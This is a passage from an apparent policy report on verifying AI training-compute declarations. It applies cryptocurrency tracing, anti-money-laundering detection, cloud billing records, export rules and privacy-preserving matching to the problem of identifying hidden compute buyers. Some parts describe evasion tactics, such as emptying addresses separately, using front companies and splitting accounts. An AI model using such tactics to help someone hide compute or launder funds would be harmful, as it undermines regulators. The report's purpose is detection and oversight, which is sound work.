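In *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023) started from the known addresses of 141 criminal groups and used the common-input rule to look for more. They found none for 40% of the groups, and they think criminals are probably evading the rule. A gang can do this easily by emptying each address in a separate transaction, because the rule then can't link the addresses, even when all the money goes to the same place.

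Grouping addresses can miss most of the money, as it did with the DeadBolt ransomware, which attacked storage devices. Gomez and colleagues started with 34 addresses known to have received payments, and the common-input rule could not add any more. Those addresses gave an estimated revenue of $63,000. But DeadBolt's operators released a decryption key on the blockchain whenever a victim paid, which allowed the researchers to find possibly nearly all the payments. These came to $2.47 million, 39 times the first estimate.

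Grouping can also include too many addresses. Some criminals take payment at an address that an exchange controls on their behalf. Expanding from that address adds thousands or even millions of addresses belonging to the exchange's customers, and Gomez and colleagues found that methods that don't exclude such addresses can hugely overestimate revenue. So an estimate based on clusters isn't always a minimum, although Chainalysis's clusters for the three seized services came close to giving one.

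Lawful companies also have ordinary business reasons to split their funds between addresses. Saggese and colleagues describe how crypto providers keep money for daily withdrawals in internet-connected "hot" wallets and larger reserves in more secure "warm" or "cold" ones. A provider moves money between these wallets but need not spend from them together, so the common-input rule can easily fail to link them to one owner. In the Austrian data, 41.1% of all transfers by value took place within a single provider. An analyst who missed those links would have counted the transfers as business between different parties.

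### Applying the results to other accounts

All of these tests concern cryptocurrency addresses, and none measures how well cloud accounts can be grouped. The figures vary so much even within Bitcoin that they can't simply be applied to cloud accounts. The common-input rule linked about 69% of addresses on average in the wallets Nick studied, but its recall was only 0.44 in the full clusters that Müller and colleagues scored.

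A rule's precision depends on how common same-owner pairs are in the data, even if the rule works equally well everywhere. Suppose a rule recognises 90% of same-owner pairs and wrongly matches 1% of the rest. In a test set of 1,000 pairs, half of which have the same owner, it finds 450 true matches and 5 false ones, a precision of 99%. Among 100,000 pairs of which only 100 have the same owner, it finds 90 true matches and 999 false ones, a precision of 8%. A test set of known front companies would therefore make almost any rule look more precise than it would be on a provider's whole customer list.

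The most common error to expect from a cautious method is a missed link between accounts. If a buyer's known accounts used too little computing for a declarable run, the buyer may still have others that the examiner hasn't found. If the known accounts already used more than the declared amount, missed links don't matter, but the examiner has to be sure that those accounts all belong to the same buyer.

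A cloud provider could measure these errors by copying the design of Müller and colleagues' study. It would ask a sample of customers for a full list of their accounts, have an analyst group the accounts without seeing the lists, and then compare the groups with the lists. The score should count GPU-hours as well as accounts. If the analyst finds nine of a buyer's ten accounts, but the missed account did 80% of the computing, recall is 0.9 by accounts and 0.2 by GPU-hours.

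## How investigators follow money from source to sink

Investigators group accounts to work out who probably controls them, but finding out where the money came from or went is a separate task called tracing. Tracing follows funds between a source, such as a theft victim's wallet, and a sink, where somebody spent the money or cashed it out.

### Paths between clusters

Investigators usually group addresses into clusters before they trace payments, to get a smaller map. Each cluster becomes one node, and all the payments from one cluster to another become one edge, an arrow labeled with their total. Haslhofer, Hanslbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases*, built such a map for prosecutors in Bavaria. Many of the victims in these cases had put money into fake trading platforms. Typically, a victim bought bitcoins at a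 lawful exchange and sent them to an address the criminals controlled. The criminals passed the coins through a network of other addresses and cashed them out at an exchange.

That last exchange is a useful sink because it normally has to identify its customers. The ledger shows that coins arrived there, and the exchange can tell the police whose account received them. Such maps can also connect investigations. Haslhofer and colleagues linked 41% of 34 trading fraud cases to one another because different victims' money had gone to the same addresses or collecting wallets.

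Errors in grouping carry over into tracing. Möser and Narayanan tested two typical analyses, including one that measured the money flowing from darknet markets to exchanges, and found that incomplete grouping put the results off by at least 11% to 14%.

The order of payments matters too. If B paid C on Monday and A paid B on Tuesday, the payments form a path from A through B to C, but none of A's money can have reached C that way. *Efficient Densest Flow Queries in Transaction Flow Networks (Complete Version)* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which 7 units seem able to flow from source to sink, but only 2 can when each account must receive money before spending it.

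### Rules for mixed funds

A path doesn't show how much stolen money travelled along it, because the accounts on the way may also hold other money. Suppose an account holds 6 clean units, receives 4 stolen ones and then pays out 5. How much of the payment investigators count as stolen, or "tainted", depends on the rule they use.

| Rule | Assumption | Tainted units in the payment of 5 | Tainted units left in the account |
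|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | Any stolen money taints everything it mixes with | 5 | 5 |
| Haircut | Each payment carries the same share of stolen money as the account | 2 | 2 |
| First in, first out (FIFO) | The oldest money leaves first | 0 | 4 |
| Last in, first out (LIFO) | The newest money leaves first | 4 | 0 |

The poison rule turns 4 stolen units into 10 tainted ones. The haircut rule keeps the total at 4 but spreads it further with every payment. *Tendrils of Crime* (Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson, 2019) applied both rules to a couple of major bitcoin thefts from 2014 and found that by 2017 they tainted more than 90% of active wallets, too many for an investigator to make much use of. *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) finds the haircut rule unsuitable for tracking for the same reason, though useful as a baseline for judging other rules.

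FIFO keeps the stolen units together. If the account in the example pays out another 3, the first is clean and the other 2 are stolen. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues favour this rule, partly because it has legal authority. An English judge applied it to a bank account in Clayton's case in 1816, and the ruling remains a precedent in Britain, Canada and many other Commonwealth countries.

Courts don't always follow it, however. English judges can set it aside where it would be impractical or unjust. Since *Re Hallett's Estate* (1880), they have presumed that a trustee who mixes trust money with his own spends his own first. In *United States v. Banco Cafetero Panama* (1986), a US appeals court let the government treat drug money as either the first or the last to leave an account. Under that approach, the government could claim 4 units of the payment in the example, or none.

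The choice of tracing rule is a convention because the units in an account are interchangeable, and no record could show which of them left. First in, first out (FIFO) gives a definite answer, but *Analysis of Cryptocurrency Transactions from a Network Perspective* (2020) points out that the order it relies on may be inaccurate. An investigator who reports that 40% of a payment was stolen should therefore name the rule that produced the figure.

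### Laundering patterns

Between putting criminal money into the financial system and spending it, launderers move it around to hide where it came from. This stage, called layering, often leaves recognisable shapes on the map of payments. Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, define eight, including these:

- Fan-out: one account pays at least two others.
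- Fan-in: at least two accounts pay into one.
- Scatter-gather: one account pays several intermediaries, which all pay the same final account.
- Cycle: money passes through other accounts and returns to the one where it started.

In each pattern the launderer controls all the accounts, even if shell companies appear to own them. Ordinary business produces some of the same patterns. An employer paying wages creates a fan-out, and a shop taking payments creates a fan-in. *AMLgentex* (2025) includes both among the normal patterns in its simulated data. A scatter-gather is harder to explain as ordinary business, since the first account could usually have paid the last one directly.

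### Searching for dense flows

An investigator can also search for large sums passing quickly through a small group of accounts, without specifying the exact pattern of transfers. *FlowScope* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm for this that a bank can run on its own transfers. The algorithm relies on the fact that launderers move a lot of money through few accounts and leave little in the intermediate ones, where the bank could freeze it.

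1. The program sorts accounts into outside accounts that send money into the bank, middle accounts within the bank, and outside accounts that receive money from it.
2. It scores each middle account by taking the smaller of the amounts that came in and went out, and subtracting four times the difference between them.
3. It adds up these scores and divides the total by the number of accounts in the group, including the senders and receivers.
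4. It starts with every account in the data, removes the one that contributes least, and recalculates. It repeats this until one layer is empty, then returns the group that had the highest score along the way.

A middle account that receives 100 and passes on 98 scores 98 − 4 × 2 = 90. One that receives 100 and passes on 60 scores 60 − 4 × 40 = −100, so the method soon drops households and firms that keep much of their income.

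Li and colleagues tested FlowScope on about 44 million transfers from one week at a real bank. The data contained one known laundering group, with four senders, twelve middle accounts and two receivers. FlowScope was the only method they tested that identified exactly those accounts. It also matched the other methods' accuracy when the group had moved roughly 10% less money. One group is not much evidence, and in most of their other tests the researchers inserted the laundering themselves, in the layered form that FlowScope is designed to detect.

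The user must also tell FlowScope how many layers to search. *Topology-Agnostic Detection of Temporal Money Laundering Flows in Billion-Scale Transactions* (2023) describes a real case in which money took routes of two different lengths. FlowScope would have needed a separate run for each length, and neither run would have found enough money to reach the alert threshold.

Jiang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the most money that could have moved from a set of sources to a set of sinks through transfers in chronological order, by any route. They divide this by the number of sources and sinks, so that a few accounts moving a lot of money stand out from a large institution with many customers. Grab, a payments company in Southeast Asia, uses their method. In a test on card fraud, 64.9% of the suspects listed by an older program were fraudulent. The new method narrowed that list, and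 95.8% of the remaining suspects were fraudulent. These figures measure precision, so they don't count any fraudsters the narrowing removed.

### Scores on simulated bank data

Real bank data are hard to obtain, and they are badly labelled because banks never detect most laundering. Altman and colleagues therefore built AMLworld, a simulation in which people and companies pay wages, buy goods and hold accounts at many banks. Some of them earn money from crimes such as smuggling and then launder it. The program tracks that money from the start, so it can label every laundering transaction. These make up about one in 800 transactions in the "high-illicit" datasets and one in 1,750 in the "low-illicit" ones.

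Researchers score models on AMLworld by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The best results in *MEGA* are still among the highest published, and *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) cites one of them in its comparison of work on the benchmark. All come from neural networks that learn from the graph of payments. These are the top scores that *MEGA* (2024) reports, out of 100:

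| Dataset | High-illicit | Low-illicit |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 75.8 | 46.3 |
| Medium | 78.3 | 49.4 |
| Large | 77.0 | 38.3 |

If precision and recall were equal, a model with a score of 78 would find 780 of every 1,000 laundering transactions and raise 220 false alarms, while a model with a score of 38 would find 380 and raise 620. The models do much worse when laundering is rarer, and hidden training runs would also be rare among cloud customers.

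The patterns described above account for part of what a model can learn. *BlazingAML* (2026) trained a simpler model on the small high-illicit dataset. The model scored 11.1 using little more than account numbers. Adding counts of the fans around each transaction and of each account's connections raised the score to 38.4, and then adding cycles and scatter-gathers raised it to 46.6.

Detection is also harder for accounts with many payments, where a few suspicious ones are easily lost among the normal ones. In *SALT-GNN*, Losavio, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) grouped test results by how many payments the receiving account had, and found that models consistently did worse on accounts with many. Their design improved F1 for these accounts by three to six points on two AMLworld datasets.

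The simulation gives a model access to every bank's transactions, whereas a real bank has only its own. *Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) tests a way around this with encryption that lets a server calculate with data it cannot read. A bank asks about one suspicious transaction, other banks send encrypted details of the transactions around it, and only the bank that asked can read the answer. The adapted model scored 64.7 on the small high-illicit dataset and took about five seconds per transaction, not counting the banks' own encryption or network delays. But the server still needs an unencrypted map of which accounts paid which, with pseudonyms in place of account numbers.

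### Where trails weaken

How well a mixer hides who paid whom depends partly on the amounts. If a Bitcoin transaction has inputs of 5 and 3 and outputs of 5 and 3, an analyst can match them by amount. If both inputs and both outputs are 5, two matchings are possible and the ledger doesn't show which is correct. *Shedding Light on Complex Bitcoin Mixer Transactions* reports that about 90% of possible mixing transactions have a unique solution, and that its shortcuts leave only 0.021% too complex to classify. These figures overstate how well analysts can trace mixers, because the definition of a possible mixing transaction also covers many ordinary payments. Mixing services often use equal amounts to prevent matching, and Smolenkova and colleagues count 10.5 million transactions with more than one plausible solution.

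Moving money between blockchains also breaks the trail, because each blockchain has its own ledger. Somebody who swaps bitcoin for ether leaves a payment on one ledger and a receipt on the other, and the investigator has to match them by amount and time or get the records of the service that made the swap. Haslhofer and colleagues note that criminals increasingly automate such moves and use decentralised exchanges, which don't identify their customers. It can help investigators when people carelessly reuse cryptographic keys across blockchains. *Shedding Light on Complex Bitcoin Mixer Transactions* describes research that found such reuse on Bitcoin, Ethereum and other networks.

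Cash leaves no record of who held it between a withdrawal and the next deposit. An investigator may suspect that $48,000 deposited in one city came from $50,000 withdrawn in another a week earlier, but needs evidence from outside the ledger to confirm it, such as travel records or a witness.

Investigators lose the trail at accounts that pool many customers' money, even when every transaction is visible. An exchange may receive stolen coins from one customer and use them to pay another customer's withdrawal. Tracing those coins out of the exchange would lead to an unrelated customer, whichever taint rule the investigator used. Only the exchange's internal books show whose balance rose when the coins arrived, so investigators normally stop at the exchange and ask for them.

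### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within days. The thieves swapped most of the ether for bitcoin through THORChain, a service that exchanges coins between blockchains, and spread the bitcoin over tens of thousands of wallets.

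Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in March 2025 that almost 89% of the stolen money was still traceable. In late April, two months after the theft, he reported that about 69% was traceable, 28% had "gone dark", mostly after passing through mixers, and just under 4% was frozen. Investigators could trace far more of the money than they could freeze, because freezing money requires a company that controls it and is willing to act, and no company controls the coins in a thief's own wallet.

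### Tracing backwards from a cloud provider

An examiner checking a training run would start at the sink, which is a cloud provider. The provider and the name on the customer account are already known, so the examiner would trace the money backward to find out who supplied it. Tracing methods can run in this direction. *Tracking Mixed Bitcoins* (2020) describes following taint back through earlier transactions, possibly to the point where the coins were created. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues point out that FIFO is exactly reversible, so it gives the same links in both directions.

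The results would still depend on the rule. Suppose the 6 units in the earlier example came from an investor and the 4 from a foreign company, and the payment of 5 settled a cloud bill. Under FIFO, the investor funded the whole bill. The foreign company funded 4 of the 5 under LIFO and 2 under the haircut rule. None of these figures shows whether the investor or the foreign company decided what the computers would do. A bank that lends to an AI developer funds the developer's training runs without controlling them, so an examiner would need evidence of control as well as a trail of payments.

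Tracing backwards can also branch quickly. The money behind a cloud bill may come from thousands of the customer's own customers, and unlike with stolen coins, there is no crime to identify the right branch. The date rule removes some branches, because money that arrived after a payment cannot have funded it. But cloud companies often bill in arrears, so the money may arrive weeks after the computing.

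The patterns are more helpful if one buyer has funded several customer accounts that seem unrelated. Money that leaves one company, passes through five others and ends at the same cloud provider forms a scatter-gather pattern. If the five companies spend nearly all the money they receive on cloud bills, they also resemble FlowScope's middle accounts. An investment fund that backs five real start-ups would produce a similar pattern, although the start-ups would presumably spend much of the money on salaries and rent.

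Losavio and colleagues found that models do worse on busy recipients, and a provider's bank account is one. But the provider knows which customer each payment was for, so the examiner can trace back from individual customers, starting with those that used the most computing.

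## Obtaining customer, payment and usage records

An examiner needs a cloud provider's records to find out which customers used the most computing. Providers already keep most of the necessary records because they have to bill customers. Getting permission to read the records is harder, especially when a customer has accounts with several providers.

### What providers already hold

Providers collect data on their customers for billing, marketing, improving the service and meeting legal duties, according to Heim and colleagues. These records are the most useful for checking a training run:

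- Account details, such as the customer's name, address, telephone number, and payment card or bank account.
- The times of logins and the IP addresses they came from. An IP address is the number that identifies a connection to the internet.
- Orders, including the type and number of chips and how long the customer reserved them.
- The hours for which each server was assigned to the customer.
- The amount of data that moved between servers and in or out of the data centre.
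- In some cases, readings from the chips themselves, such as power draw and how busy each chip was.

Providers don't always have the chip readings. A customer who rents a whole server may control all the software on it and can turn off the program that reports the readings. The provider can still measure the server's electricity use and network traffic from outside.

Network traffic and power use help show what kind of job was running. In a large training run, the chips must share their results at every step, so the servers exchange a lot of data in a regular rhythm for weeks. A service that answers users' questions is usually busier by day than at night. But a customer could try to disguise a job, which Heim and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

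The identity details are less reliable. A customer opening a small account types in a name, and the provider may check only that the payment card works. A customer who wants thousands of chips for months will normally have to negotiate a contract, so the provider knows more about them, though the contract may be with a little-known subsidiary.

### A sample billing line

Cloud providers' bills used to differ a lot. The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) is an open standard that gives their columns the same names and meanings. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle can all export bills in this format. The table shows part of one invented line, for one server on one day.

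| FOCUS field | Sample entry | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| BillingAccountName | Northlake Labs | Which account the charge belongs to | Who owns or controls Northlake Labs |
| SubAccountName | team-b | How the customer divides its work | Whether team-b is really another business |
| ChargePeriodStart and ChargePeriodEnd | 5 October 2026, 00:00, to 6 October, 00:00 | When the charge applied | Whether the chips were busy all day |
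| RegionName | Norway | Where the server is | Where its user is |
| ResourceId | srv-0192 | Which server it was | Which other servers worked on the same job |
| SkuPriceDetails | 8 H100 chips | What hardware the customer rented | How fast it ran |
| ConsumedQuantity and ConsumedUnit | 24 hours | How much time the customer used | How many operations the chips performed |
| BilledCost | $0 | What this line adds to the invoice | What the computing was worth |
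| EffectiveCost | $480 | The cost after spreading out any prepayment | When the customer paid, or from which bank account |
| Tags | project: support-chatbot | How the customer labelled the work | Whether the label is true |

Eight chips for 24 hours come to 192 GPU-hours. If Northlake rented 256 such servers for 30 days, the bill would have 7,680 similar lines totaling about 1.47 million GPU-hours.

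The billed cost is zero because Northlake, in this example, paid for a year of computing in advance. FOCUS records that purchase on a separate line, then assigns a share of it to each later use as the effective cost. Large AI developers often reserve capacity this way, so an examiner who searched for high daily charges could overlook the heaviest users. An examiner could also overestimate how much training a developer did from what it spent, because the developer may have left some of its reserved chips idle.

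The standard was designed to help customers control their spending, so it lacks some information an examiner needs. It doesn't include the customer's owners or login addresses, which the examiner would have to get from the provider's account files and match by account number. A smaller provider may also bill a large customer a single monthly charge for a whole cluster of machines. That charge shows how much capacity the customer reserved, but the examiner would need the provider's technical logs to learn how much the customer used.

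### What a know-your-customer duty would add

To fill the gap in identity information, Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that customers above a compute threshold be required to tell the provider who owns them, who their directors are and what they plan to do with the computing. The provider would check the answers and watch for use that went beyond the stated project. For example, if a customer said it needed 200 chips for a month to adapt an existing model but was running 4,000 three weeks later, the provider would see the increase in its ordinary usage data and, because it exceeded the stated plan, would have a reason to ask questions.

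The government would define the "high-risk" profiles that providers must report. Egan and Heim argue that the scheme needs no privacy trade-off, because providers already know how much computing each customer uses. Their argument holds for measuring usage, but collecting directors' identity documents and sending reports to a government would be new intrusions. Their better argument on privacy is that very few customers would reach the high threshold.

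In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would have collected customers' payment sources and IP addresses, among other details. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered US customers, who include many of the developers with the largest training runs.

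The department had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025, and it appears not to have done so since. That month President Trump revoked the executive order that was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks kept their legal basis, an earlier order that Trump had signed in January 2021. For now, an examiner can't assume that a US provider has verified who owns its customers.

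### Who may read the records

The simplest way to get these records is through the developer, which can download its own bills or allow its cloud provider to release them. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model, but not from the developer's cloud provider. The Commission can fine a developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers.

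Bills supplied by the developer are weak evidence on their own, because the developer could leave out an account it wants to hide. The Commission could reduce this risk by asking for written consent covering every account the developer or its affiliates control, then having the provider search its own files. But the Commission can't ask for consent from a developer it doesn't know about. To find one that has sent no notice, it would need access to records of customers who have not consented.

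In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs much of the access to these records. An agency with subpoena power can subpoena a cloud customer's name, address, session times, types of service and means of payment, including a card or bank account number. For most other customer records, probably including detailed usage figures, the agency needs the customer's consent, a warrant or a court order. To get the court order, it must show that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. An agency could therefore find it easier to learn who paid than how many GPU-hours they used, although the hours are much better evidence of training compute.

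The same Act generally stops providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but lets them give private parties records that don't include the content of communications. A private auditor might therefore get usage data more easily than a regulator, if the provider's contracts allowed it.

European data protection law covers data about people rather than companies. A company's monthly GPU-hours are normally a business secret rather than personal data, but the names of its directors and the login addresses of its staff usually are personal data. An examiner who starts with usage totals and asks for names only where a total is high will have fewer requests for personal data to justify.

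### The US rule of November 2026

The newest official test of who is renting AI chips comes from export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, brought it into force on 19 November 2026. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by renting the chips in a third country, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The US government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

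Until then, renting was largely outside the export rules. The bureau decided in 2009 that the rules did not cover providing cloud computing, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. A week before the rule took effect, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Chinese firms were trying to reserve capacity abroad before the US government acted.

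The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the seller has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the licence requirement by declining to ask.

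A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds for different number lengths comparable, since a chip that handles 16-bit numbers at half the speed has the same TPP. The threshold is about 760 H100s.

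TPP measures how fast the hardware can work, while a declaration gives the total amount of computing a training run used. A data centre that provides 13 million TPP for one afternoon is over the US threshold, but the computing done in that time would be far below any threshold for declaring a model. A customer with 11 million TPP stays below the US threshold no matter how many months it keeps the chips.

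Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily avoid the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centres", which are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. Two linked sites that each provide 7 million TPP to Chinese companies would count as 14 million, whereas each would stay below the limit if they were not linked. The rule therefore provides no general way to add up what one customer rents from unrelated providers.

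The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to changes after the chips have been delivered. A data centre that later starts providing significant volumes to the listed companies will need a licence. Those that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one if they want to continue. The bureau decides applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people on social media.

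The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the main issues to include the threshold and how linked sites are added up.

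### Ownership checks under the rule

The duty to check ownership is probably the most useful part of the rule for an examiner. Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on each customer and find out whether anybody in the listed countries owns or controls it, even through other companies. An operator can't tell which customers have a Chinese parent without checking all of them, so many operators will end up with better ownership files on customers of every nationality.

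A customer's name is not enough, because it may not reveal who owns the company. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that the British cloud company Nscale rented the chips, held in a Norwegian data centre, to Spring (SG), a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

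A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 2,000 of them have a combined TPP of 72 million, six times the new threshold. Whether Nscale now needs a licence to continue could still depend on what the chips are used for, because ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems. The bill would look much the same whether Spring was ranking videos or training a language model. Someone would need the traffic and chip readings, or an explanation from ByteDance, to tell the difference.

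Compliance with the US rule depends on who owns the customer and how much hardware it can use, not on whether anybody has declared a training run. A European or American developer could train a model far above the EU threshold without giving notice, in a data centre that complied fully with the rule, and nothing in the rule would reveal the omission. US law also restricts the release of information from export licence applications, so European officials would probably have to ask the data centre or the developer for the same facts.

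The rule applies to chips that cross a border or change hands abroad. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman of the research firm SemiAnalysis note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would address this more directly by letting the government control remote access as it now controls exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending. Even if it passes, it will be an export control law, and any link to training declarations would have to be established separately.

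### Why one provider's records are not enough

Large developers often use more than one cloud for ordinary commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues mention that Anthropic works with both Amazon and Google. An examiner with only Amazon's records would see part of the company's usage but not know what share it was, and so would learn very little from a total below the declared figure.

Banks have the same problem with laundered money, and central banks have tested how much combining the banks' data would help. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, ran Project Aurora, which simulated payments in several countries and compared ways of monitoring them. In the 2023 results, combined monitoring found up to three times as many laundering schemes as banks working alone, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. The simulation's designers chose how the criminals behaved,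 so the finding that combined monitoring works better is more reliable than the size of the improvement.

Project Hertha, which the same organisation ran with the Bank of England, is a closer parallel to the cloud check. It tested how much the operator of a payment system could help banks detect crime, given that it sees payments between all the banks but knows little about the account holders. An examiner with usage totals from every provider but no identity files would be in a similar position. On simulated data covering 1.8 million accounts, the operator's analysis helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts. For kinds of crime that the banks had not seen before, the gain was 26%. These gains are useful but much smaller than Aurora's, which suggests that a wide view of payments can't replace knowing the customer.

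### The Dutch banks' joint venture

In 2020, five Dutch banks, including ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO, founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland, which looked for suspicious patterns in the combined payments of their business customers. The banks replaced names and account numbers with codes before sending the data.

The codes didn't settle the legal question. The Dutch government drafted a law to give joint monitoring a firmer basis, and in 2022 the country's data protection authority warned that it would lead to mass surveillance by banks. A 2024 EU regulation against money laundering allows banks to share information in partnerships, but its limits focus this sharing on higher-risk customers, whereas the venture had been analysing everybody's payments. That summer the banks decided to wind it down in its existing form.

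Cloud providers could make a better case for pooling. The Dutch venture had to search the payments of a huge number of ordinary businesses to find a few criminals. Only a small number of customers rent thousands of AI chips, and nearly all of them are companies, so a scheme limited to those customers would collect far less personal data. It would still need a law that permits it, and the Dutch experience suggests getting that law before pooling begins. Competition law is another obstacle, since providers would exchange information about their best customers. Egan and Heim recommend that the US government publish guidance on how providers can share information without breaking antitrust rules.

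### Ways to match customers between providers

In a central register, every provider would send its large customers' details and GPU-hours to one public body. This arrangement is best for finding connections, because an analyst can compare all the records at once and notice, for example, that "Northlake Labs" and "North Lake Laboratories Ltd" share a director. It is also the worst for privacy, because the register would show which companies were training large models and roughly when, which would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. A minimum size for reporting would keep out small customers, but if it were too high, a buyer could stay out of the register by using many small accounts.

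Providers could send codes instead of names by putting each customer's company registration number through a hash function, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same code and is very hard to reverse. Two providers with the same customer would produce the same code, so the public body could add up the customer's hours without knowing its name. The providers would have to mix a secret key into the calculation because registration numbers are short. If they have eight digits, there are only 100 million possibilities, and without a key anyone with an ordinary computer could calculate all the codes and look up the names. Whoever held the key could still identify customers. European law generally treats coded data about people as personal data for anyone who has the means to decode it.

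Private matching, which cryptographers call private set intersection, avoids sending a readable list to anybody. In a common version, it works like this:

1. Provider A scrambles its customers' registration numbers with a secret key and sends them to provider B. B does the same with its own list and key.
2. Each provider scrambles the other's list a second time, using its own key.
3. The mathematics makes the order of the keys irrelevant, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same doubly scrambled number.
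4. The providers compare the two lists. They learn which customers they share, and nothing about the rest except how many there are.

More elaborate versions can add up each shared customer's GPU-hours and reveal only the customers whose total passes a limit. Suppose Northlake used 800,000 H100-hours at one provider and 700,000 at another. At the chip's full rated speed, neither amount reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, but the total does. The calculation could give the examiner Northlake's name without telling either provider what the other had sold. The remaining privacy risk is that a provider could add companies it suspects are a rival's customers to its own list to see whether they match, so somebody would need to audit the lists. Ten providers would also have 45 pairs to compare, unless all ten joined a single calculation.

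Coded identifiers and private matching both work only if providers hold exactly the same identifier for a customer. One wrong digit in a registration number produces a completely different code, and a provider that never verified the number may not have it. These methods would work much better if a know-your-customer duty required providers to verify an identifier for every large customer. Even then, two front companies with one owner would have different registration numbers and would not match. Providers could also match on the verified owner, but if the owner had put the companies in other people's names, an analyst would have to compare the companies' payments, logins and usage.

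## Grouping cloud accounts under one buyer

An examiner who has a cloud provider's records must still work out which accounts belong to the same buyer. The better rules for grouping Bitcoin addresses all rely on acts that would be against people's interests unless they shared control, and an examiner can look for such acts in cloud records too. The common-input rule, which groups Bitcoin addresses that fund one transaction, doesn't itself apply to cloud accounts, because no cloud bill needs several accounts to sign it. Change-address rules don't apply either, because cloud customers receive no change.

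### Signals that link accounts

The closest equivalent to a Bitcoin private key is an access key, a secret code that lets a program send commands to a cloud account. A key normally belongs to one account, but the owners of other accounts can give it permission to act in theirs, and the provider's logs can show when it does. Few companies would grant broad permissions to a stranger, because the stranger could copy their models, delete their data or run up their bills.

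Accounts that are not under common control can more easily share the other signals, which the table ranks from hardest to easiest to share. The order is a judgement, since nobody appears to have measured it on cloud accounts.

| Shared signal | What sharing it would cost strangers | How separate customers can still share it |
|---|---|---|
| Access keys or administrator logins | Each could take or destroy the other's work | One technical firm runs both accounts |
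| Large private data transfers between the accounts | The data may include a valuable model | One customer supplies data to the other |
| Card or bank account | The cardholder pays for everything the other uses | An investor or grant programme pays for both |
| Tax number | One company takes on the other's tax records | A reseller's number appears on both bills |
| Directors | The director is legally responsible for both companies | An investor sits on both boards |
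| One account that pays for several | The payer owes the whole bill | Paying for others is the payer's business |
| Login address | Almost nothing | They share an office, campus or private network |
| Reseller | Nothing | The reseller is popular |

A common payer is the easiest of these signals to find. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a customer can put its accounts into an "organization", in which one management account pays the charges of all the others. These organizations are a good starting point because the customer has already grouped the accounts.

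The most convincing signals that accounts share a buyer mostly work within one provider. An Amazon access key doesn't open a Google account, and Amazon can see data leaving for Google but may not know which customer receives it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing and usage records as usable for monitoring now, but notes that each provider's records cover only its own services. To link accounts at different providers, an examiner would depend more on bank details, tax numbers, owners and login addresses.

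Those details are also easier to fake. Heim and colleagues note that customers can potentially falsify names, card details, IP addresses and device identifiers, but would find it very hard or impossible to alter the record of what hardware they ordered and how long they used it. An examiner can therefore be more confident about how much computing an account used than about who was behind it. Buyers who deliberately conceal their ownership will avoid most of the signals in the table, but many companies have several accounts for ordinary reasons and don't try to hide it.

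### Weighing the signals

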